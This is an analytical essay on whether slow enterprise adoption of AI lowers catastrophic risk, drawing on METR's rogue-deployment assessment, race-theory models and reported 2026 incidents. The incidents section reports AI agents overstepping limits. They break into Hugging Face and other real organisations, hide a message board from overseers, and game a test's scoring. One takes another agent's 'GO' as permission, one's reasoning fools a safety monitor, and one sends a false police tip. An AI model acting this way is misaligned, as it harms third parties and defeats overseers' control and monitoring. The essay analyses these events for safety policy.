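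METR assessed whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered means (what harm the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made one that was hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. These findings are a warning of sorts that didn't depend on enterprise adoption.

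In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes its assessment as the most rigorous independent study so far of catastrophic risk from AI development, but acknowledges its limits. Any of the four companies could have silently withdrawn partway through, and each could remove its own non-public information from the report. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. One reader commented that METR needs the companies' goodwill more than they need its assessment.

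A government inspector wouldn't depend on a lab's goodwill, but Mehta notes that even EU law barely covers internal tools. Anthropic has offered more access voluntarily. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to its employees'. Evaluators who work there every day would notice changes that a one-month assessment could miss.

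### How much of the research AI does

A laboratory that uses AI to build better AI could pull further ahead of its customers. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's measurements of itself, which reflect well on the coding tool it sells.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Similar claims have been premature before. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, the press reported that this had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) concludes that it probably hadn't. In January 2026, a company spokesperson put the share at Anthropic between 70% and 90%, according to Fortune (2026).

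Anthropic's other measures cover speed and judgement:

| Measure | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Anthropic calls this almost certainly an overstatement of productivity |
| Staff estimates of their own output | Median of about 4 times what they would produce without AI | Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower |
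| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3 times faster in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | People fixed the goal and the measure of success |
| Choosing the next step in a research session | Claude's choice beat the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone off course, and another copy of Claude was the judge |

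In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any human). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated closely on more than 90%, and had not reached AL5 in any area.

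Neither share is a measure of speed. Suppose AI takes over a fraction $a$ of all the work and does it $s$ times as fast as people. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}$$

If writing code takes 40% of the time on a project, and AI writes 80% of the code ten times as fast, $a$ is 0.32 and the project goes only 1.4 times as fast. Engineers still have to decide what to build, review the results and wait for experiments to finish. To reach the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain, AI working at ten times human speed would have to do about 83% of all the work.

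Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is well suited to this work. In one experiment, agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

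In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, while the field's central ideas change much more slowly. They refer to a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. A laboratory that runs eight times as many experiments may therefore learn much less than eight times as much. It also needs chips for all of them, since, as Anthropic observes, running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power.

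This dispute matters for the most dramatic scenarios, in which AI soon designs its successors without help. But even without those scenarios, Premise 5 can fail if capabilities improve faster than institutions learn. Capabilities have been improving quickly while people still set the direction of research.

### Comparing the speeds

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. By this measure, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the length now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

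If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{t/d}$ in $t$ months. The EU's reporting duties for uses such as hiring begin in December 2027, eighteen months after Anthropic published its estimate. At the faster rate, a doubling every four months, the length would double 4.5 times in that period and grow by a factor of about 23. Models that started at 12-hour tasks would then complete tasks that take a person about seven working weeks. The table applies the same formula to other lessons from enterprise use and driverless cars.

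| Lesson | Time taken | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway delays deletions sent by software | Days | Almost none | Almost none |
| The wholesaler first loosens its agent's limit | 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Cruise admits that it filed a false crash report | 13 months | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |
| The EU's reporting duties take effect | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |

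The table shows how much the problem depends on who has to learn. An engineering fix can easily keep pace with the models, but a new law can't, even at the slower rate.

A 23-fold increase in task length doesn't mean a 23-fold increase in danger, and an eighteen-month extrapolation could be badly wrong. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure, so the newest part of the trend is also the least certain. Anthropic describes a possible future in which progress stalls because training methods reach their limits or chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely because it hasn't yet seen any of its measures level off. It also says a stall would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, so premise 5 is safest in that future.

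Lessons also differ in how long they last. Railway's 48-hour delay protects customers from any model that sends an ordinary deletion command, including models that don't exist yet. A measured error rate goes out of date much sooner. Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview by April 2026, so a firm that began a six-month trial of Opus 4.5 in November would have been studying a superseded model by the end. If the wholesaler changed models every five months, it would have evidence from at most 10,000 invoices about each one. It could not rule out error rates below about 3 in 10,000, however many years it used AI.

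Enterprise experience is most useful when it changes the controls around a model, such as its permissions, its logs and the ways to undo its actions. Enterprises are also most likely to learn these lessons in time. Experience that only builds trust in a particular model tends to lose its value when that model is replaced.

### State hazard and step hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger that respond differently to a change of pace. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model with a given capability in the world. The longer people use the model, the more chances it has to do harm. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast.

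The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* combines them. It gives the chance of catastrophe per month as

$$\lambda=(h+kv)\,e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the state hazard, $k$ is the step hazard for one unit of capability, and $v$ is the number of units gained per month. $S$ is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Without safety research, gaining one unit of capability over $T$ months carries a total hazard of $hT+k$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-(hT+k)}$.

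Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard is 0.05. If the advance takes 12 months, the total hazard is 0.17 and the probability of catastrophe is about 16%. If it takes 24 months, the total is 0.29 and the probability rises to 25%, because people are exposed to equally dangerous models for twice as long. Slowing down reduces the risk only if people use the extra time to make the models safer. If safety research halved both hazards throughout the slower period, the probability would be about 13%, slightly lower than with the fast advance.

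Slow, bounded adoption mainly lowers $h$. A wholesaler that limits its agent, or a hospital that waits a year to adopt one, gives AI fewer chances to do harm. But the developer's own agents also contribute to $h$, and customers don't control them. Customers have even less effect on the step hazard, $k$, because training a more capable model is equally dangerous however many customers the current one has. They can reduce $k$ only indirectly, if their reluctance slows research and the developer uses the delay to make the next step safer.

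The paper's numerical scenario allows a rough estimate of the effect. It uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if developers advance at full speed from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The scenario divides the hazard equally between state and step. If customers' use accounts for half of the state hazard, which seems generous, and slow adoption removes that half, the total hazard falls by a quarter and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 65%. Many people would reject the starting figure. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%, and from 10%, the same reduction in hazard lowers the probability to about 7.6%.

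The scenario's timing is a bigger problem for premise 5 than its totals. The full-speed advance takes 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, because research speeds up as the models improve and the later models are more dangerous. A company that reviews its agents every quarter would hold perhaps one review in those three months. These numbers depend on the forecasters' judgements and the paper's assumptions, so they show what premise 5 would face in the scenario but not whether the scenario is accurate.

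In this model, wide use can help safety knowledge grow. Half of the usual growth needs no dedicated computing power, and the paper's example is what a laboratory learns from studying its deployed models. If slow adoption halved that part, safety knowledge would grow a quarter more slowly. So slower adoption that lowers state hazard could also leave the developer less prepared for the next step.

### Whether slower customers slow research

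Slow adoption can both hinder and help a developer's research. Customers' payments help the developer buy computing power, so slow sales may leave it with less. But chips it doesn't need to serve customers are available for research.

Slow adoption frees computing power for research but also reduces the revenue that pays for it. Let $i$ be the share of a developer's computing power that customers use, and $r$ the share that their payments cover. If sales fall by a fraction $q$, customers free up $qi$ of the computing power, but the developer can no longer afford $qr$ of it. Research therefore gains if $i > r$, and slow adoption holds it back only if customers pay for more computing power than they use.

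The scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assigns 45% of computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. It also assumes that a laboratory needs four times the computing power to do research twice as fast. Suppose sales fall by half and the developer keeps spending the same amount on safety.

| Share of computing power that customers pay for | Left for capability research | Speed of research |
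|---|---|---|
| 20%, with investors paying for the rest | 62.5% of the original total | 12% faster |
| 45%, the same as customers use | 50% | Unchanged |
| 90% | 27.5% | 26% slower |

The bottom row is the most favourable to slow adoption. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as in the scenario, the laboratory would need only about five months to regain the computing power it had for research before the drop in sales. Halving the world's use of AI would therefore gain less time than the EU lost by postponing its reporting duties.

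Investors fund data centres because they expect future sales, so a long period of disappointing adoption could reduce their spending by much more than the lost revenue. Slow adoption would probably slow research most through this drop in investment, but with a delay, because chips that developers have already ordered will still arrive. Investors might also keep spending despite weak sales if they believed that the first company to automate research would win the whole market. The model assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever happens, so it can't be used to estimate these effects.

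The value of slow adoption also depends on how developers use the chips it frees. In one week in July 2026, Anthropic gave about 6% of its research and development computing power to safety work. Of the part that AI agents used for AI research, about 12% went to safety. If freed chips were divided in the same way as the rest, around one in 17 would go to safety. Slow adoption would be quite valuable if a developer put all of them there, but customers' caution doesn't make developers do so.

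### Whether risk depends on deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the comparison of speeds misses the point, since in their view the risks come mainly from deployment. They accept that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they want to prevent capable systems from gaining power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. People and institutions have to hand over that power. In their own fields, hospitals, banks and transport regulators decide what a system may do, however capable it is. Narayanan told O'Reilly that even self-improving AI would be no exception, and that ordinary market and regulatory measures can deal with safety.

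This is a strong reply for many kinds of harm. The wholesaler's agent can't release a payment above its limit, no matter which model runs it. A new model in a laboratory doesn't control the power grid until somebody connects it. Societies can also refuse a technology that physicists understand well, as some have with nuclear power.

The reply is weaker for systems that act inside a laboratory, because by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definitions, the laboratory is deploying them. It has 30,000 agents working on real tasks with real computers. Even if danger comes from deployment, it can arrive quickly if the developers are the fastest adopters. Anthropic reported that AI wrote 70% to 90% of its code, while Fortune put the figure at about 30% for Microsoft (as of April 2025) and cited a study that found 29% for Python functions by American programmers on GitHub. *AI is Not Normal Technology*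 also criticizes the survey behind Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for slow uptake, because the survey left out companies' use of AI through their own software and probably missed the heaviest individual users.

The checks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are also weaker inside a laboratory. Agents are supposed to be tried on minor work first, but routine work at an AI company includes writing the software that trains and tests other AI systems, so an agent can be working on something consequential on its first day. Regulators supervise hospitals and banks, but a laboratory mostly supervises its own internal platform, and it is racing other laboratories.

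Narayanan and Kapoor consider an agent that escapes from an inconspicuous deployer and copies itself. They classify this as misalignment, which they regard as the most speculative of the catastrophic risks, and they would rely on the same defences that work against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure. METR's finding that rogue deployments in early 2026 would not have been robust gives their view some support, as does an escaped agent's need for money, computers and access that belong to other people.

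But organisations need these defences even if they have never adopted AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's protection depended on how well it had secured its systems, not on how carefully it had introduced AI into its own work. Institutional slowness is a liability in security. Defenders found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports that the main difficulty is now repairing flaws fast enough rather than finding them. A company that takes two years to approve an invoice agent may be just as slow to install a security update, and an agent from someone else's laboratory could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

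## The laboratory incidents of 2026 and the response to them

OpenAI called the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The incidents of 2026 are a fair test of the argument for slow adoption because developers published detailed accounts of them, and developers, governments and customers then had several months to respond. If the argument is right, such warnings should come from companies' cautious use of AI and lead to lasting changes in practices and rules.

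### From a training run to Hugging Face

The trouble began two months before the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release, and it meant to keep many of the agents off the internet and apart from one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages. Others discovered this and began to use the service as a message board. On 26 May an agent used the service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

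By 4 July the agents had sent the service so many requests that it failed. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had built a new board. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck began to look for solutions on other companies' systems, and between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face.

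Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the scoring would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's scoring did not check this, so days of hacking did not improve their results.

Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitating agent treated the message as permission and continued.

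Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, after the agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company connected its agents to the attack the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The case therefore supports premise 4 and counts against premise 3. As at the Texas City refinery, the small failures closely resembled the large one, and people saw them but did not act. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had not run such monitors on these tests.

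METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That window leaves out May and June, when OpenAI's staff missed the early signs, so the account of how the company behaved comes largely from OpenAI itself. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports a related complaint from security practitioners that OpenAI did not specify which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

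### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar cases, as its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and within a day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

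All three incidents happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into a third company and stopped once it concluded the target was real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

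In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database in April. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that they believed the real internet was a simulation. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it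 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness. If the company had kept to its July explanation, it might have cut off internet access and paid much less attention to the models. The revised explanation also showed that an automatic monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor too that nothing was real.

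When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the situation was simulated, which this time was true.

### Where the warnings came from

A faulty connection does not explain every incident. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5 that involved 10 of 122 runs. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI took 84 days to report to Australia the breach of a government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

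On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four further, milder kinds of behaviour, including getting around restrictions on data and submitting forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Most of the examples in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* come from tests. In an example from outside the tests, Mythos 5 obtained a state agency's data without paying the fee while a researcher at Anthropic was using the model.

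In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It sent the police a tip claiming that the sender remembered someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic thinks the model was inventing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone, but the company has not finished its analysis. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

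| Incident | Where it arose | Time before the developer recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Training, then testing | 9 days after the break-in, 55 days after an agent first reached the internet |
| Three organisations breached by Claude | Testing | About three months for the earliest |
| Breach by an early Opus 4.6 | Testing | About seven months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Testing | 72 days |
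| Unpaid use of a state agency's data | Internal use | Not disclosed by date; Anthropic found these cases in late September |

None of these warnings came from a customer's deployment. The same agents would have attacked Hugging Face in the same week if wholesalers and hospitals had adopted AI half as fast or twice as fast. The delays are also long by the standards of AI progress. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it more than tripled between Anthropic's January incident and its discovery.

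Developers left safeguards out of these tests to measure what the models could do, but customers' agents run with those safeguards. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how a customer's invoice-processing agent will behave. They do help explain why the warnings came from laboratories, where the models ran without the safeguards.

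There may also have been customer incidents that nobody found. Anthropic's wide search covered its own testing and training records and some logs of its models' work. No one has done a comparable search across the companies that use Claude, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not know it had happened.

### What the developers changed

Developers responded quickly. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

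Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of a problem and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The lesson travelled quickly between competitors, which is encouraging for premise 3. United Airlines' warning about Dulles did not reach TWA in six weeks, whereas OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start its search within two days. But this happened because OpenAI published, and by then Hugging Face's announcement had left OpenAI little choice.

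OpenAI's August measures left at least part of the cause in place. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused much of the remaining work on its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authority. This seems the clearest case in 2026 of a developer giving up something valuable because of a warning.

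Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed going further in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. All of these steps are voluntary, and the companies can reverse them.

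### What governments changed

OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national rules on 9 September, but the White House chose an agreement with no legal force. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. By mid-September Trump had told critics that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and a few days before the signing he said the country would not be "putting on brakes". On the day of the signing, the Associated Press reported, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

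The administration took a firmer line on 9 October, the day Anthropic reported milder incidents. Officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, attributes a statement about the incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal unit that oversees AI development and safety. Her report names no statute behind the requirement, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

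Some measures that look like responses began before the incidents. An official of the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. New York had finalised its RAISE Act by April. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, but legislators had agreed to it earlier.

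| Measure | Who took it | Legally binding? | Did the incidents prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training and testing | OpenAI, Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | No | Probably, in part |
| White House accord | US government and six companies | No | Probably, in part |
| Requirement to notify affected parties | US government | Unclear | Yes |
| FTC investigation | US regulator | The FTC can enforce consumer law | No |
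| RAISE Act | New York | Yes, from January 2027 | No |
| Postponement of high-risk duties | EU | Yes, but it loosens the rules | No |

The incidents prompted voluntary measures, and the binding ones had other origins, though the notification requirement of 9 October may turn out to be an exception. The later federal guidance on control incidents is also voluntary, and the reporting duty for the Pentagon's AI suppliers is only a Senate bill. A few months is a short time for legislation, and even after the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress took more than a year to pass a law. But premise 5 concerns speed, so a law that arrives in 2028 may not help much.

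### Why a warning may not slow a race

There is a theoretical reason to expect a weak response. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) predicted before the July attack that a warning shot alone would not slow a race to AGI. The paper first circulated in December 2025, and the current draft dates from May 2026. It models two players, such as the United States and China, who could each deploy AGI first. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower.

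Let $V$ be the value of the prize and $S$ the share of it that goes to the follower. Deployment costs the leader $I$. The AGI is safe with probability $\pi$, and if it isn't, each player suffers damage $D$. The payoffs to the leader and the follower are

$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage, $(1-\pi)D$, appears in both lines because a global catastrophe harms the follower as much as the leader. A player who compares leading with following can therefore ignore it, and will deploy once the prize is worth more than

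$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

The size of the catastrophe has dropped out of the decision, and Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A player who asked only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would wait until $L$ was positive, which requires a prize of at least

$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, each player deploys to avoid coming second, even though it expects a loss from deploying. The region grows with $D$ because $V_S$ rises and $V_P$ does not change.

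Suppose that the winner takes everything, deployment costs 10, AGI is safe with probability 0.8, and a catastrophe would cost each player 200. Then $V_P$ is 12.5 and $V_S$ is 62.5. If the prize is worth 30, deploying has an expected value of −26 and letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −40, so the player deploys. If a warning shot then convinces both players that a catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000, the two values become −186 and −200, and deploying is still better by 14.

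The warning can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a player puts the probability of safety at 0.8 for its own AGI and 0.7 for its rival's. Deploying first is now better by 34 if the damage is 200 and by 114 if it is 1,000, because the player believes its rival's AGI is more likely to cause that damage. Anthropic's July report showed a mild form of this attitude when it listed several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Six weeks later, the company had to revise its view of how far its own models were at fault.

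Tan allows that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. One way is to make the leader post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. To match the choice a planner would make for both players, the collateral has to be twice the damage, or 400 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe, but a smaller amount would still help. The other way is to share the prize, and in the example guaranteeing the follower about 44% of it would be enough. Neither the White House accord nor any other 2026 measure requires collateral or shares the prize.

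### Whether events fit the model

The continued releases fit Tan's prediction. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than eight weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September. The pauses fit less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped alone, at some cost, and a player in Tan's race has no reason to do that.

The difference may be that the 2026 incidents did not hurt all developers equally. The attack on Hugging Face damaged OpenAI's reputation and led to a Senate inquiry into the company, while its rivals suffered neither. In Tan's model, a cost that falls on the leader alone raises the threshold for deployment, just as posted collateral would. Small failures may therefore make a developer more cautious without any new law. But the pressure is only as strong as the embarrassment and legal trouble a failure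 causes, which may be much smaller than the danger it reveals.

Tan also treats a warning shot mainly as news about $D$, the size of the damage. The attack on Hugging Face taught people more about $\pi$, the chance that a developer can keep its system under control, and $\pi$ does not cancel completely. If both players in the example lowered their estimate of $\pi$ from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold for deploying would double to 25. They would still deploy for a prize of 30, so the model leaves some room for a warning to work, but not much. The events of 2026 test the model only loosely, because it concerns one final deployment that decides everything, whereas a company that delays a product by a month can still release it afterward.

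The model omits an important possibility, that both players wait. Each player compares leading with following, assuming that if it doesn't deploy, its rival will. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study what happens when rivals can see each other stop. In their model, two firms develop a technology, and the danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so once both firms stop developing it, they can keep profiting from what they have built without further risk.

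A firm in this model compares the monthly growth in its profits with the monthly risk of disaster. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 3% but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that ends all profits for both firms. The firm will continue whatever its rival does. If the monthly risk grows to 4%, it would prefer to stop as long as its rival stops too. When each firm sees immediately what the other does, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will notice and then also prefer to stop, so neither continues past the point where the risk exceeds the gain.

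Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms know the risk, so nothing in the model can surprise them. But if a warning shot convinced both firms that the risk was higher than they had thought, they would stop earlier. This is the opposite of what Tan predicts, and it depends on each firm being able to see and respond to the other's restraint.

This hopeful result weakens quickly without transparency and trust. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks the other is too likely to be a "crazy type" that would never stop, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm, because it makes waiting for the other firm to stop first more attractive.

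The leaders of two AI companies described almost this situation in January 2026, before any of the incidents became public. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. The September commitments address part of the problem, because evaluators who work inside several companies could make a pause easier to verify. Zuckerberg's reluctance and Trump's promises make it harder for any company to trust that the others would follow.

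The model also has a discouraging implication for slow adoption, though Fudenberg and Koh do not draw it. What counts is the *proportional* gain from a better model. If cautious customers halved every developer's profits at every level of technology, another month of development would still raise profits by 3%, and the firms would race exactly as far as before. Slow adoption would shorten the race only if customers became less willing to pay extra for more capable models. (The model has no research budget, so it ignores the effect of lower revenue on what a developer can afford.)

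### What enterprises learned

The clearest changes for companies that use AI came from their suppliers. In early September, Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not keep the customer's data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Companies have good reasons to want this, but it makes incidents harder to learn from. Anthropic found its January incident in August by reviewing old records. It could not do the same for a customer whose records it had never kept, so the customer would have to keep and review its own logs.

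Sophos, which sells security products, warns that an agent told to test a company's own defences may attack the company's suppliers without anyone's permission. It recommends that companies assume an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until they have proved otherwise. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show what customers did.

The Census figures show that a larger share of American businesses used AI in early October than in the spring. But they don't cover what companies allow their agents to do, so a firm that tightened its agent's permissions after July would look the same in them as a firm that did nothing. A few firms probably did tighten them, but this evidence is weak support for the claim that the incidents changed enterprise practice in general.

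The incidents held lessons for ordinary companies. The instructions for Haiku 4.5's practice tasks barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. A wholesaler that gives its invoice agent a list of forbidden actions will eventually leave something off. An agent that can only draft payments is safer because there are few things it can do.

OpenAI's agents became most dangerous on tasks they could not solve. The wholesaler's equivalent is an invoice with no matching purchase order. If the agent is judged only on completing drafts, it has a reason to choose a purchase order that nearly fits. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping. The wholesaler can do something similar by letting the agent pass such invoices to the clerk and counting that as a success.

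The agent that accepted "GO" from another agent is a warning for any company whose software will soon negotiate with its suppliers' software. The wholesaler should accept approvals only through its accounting system, whatever a message claims. Its auditors should also check the payments before reading the agent's explanations, since Mythos 5's explanations were convincing enough to mislead a monitor.

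Companies without AI agents had at least as much to learn from the incidents as companies with them, because Claude got into the three organisations through weak passwords and other basic flaws, not through any task they had given an AI system. Two of the organisations learned of the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them on 27 July.
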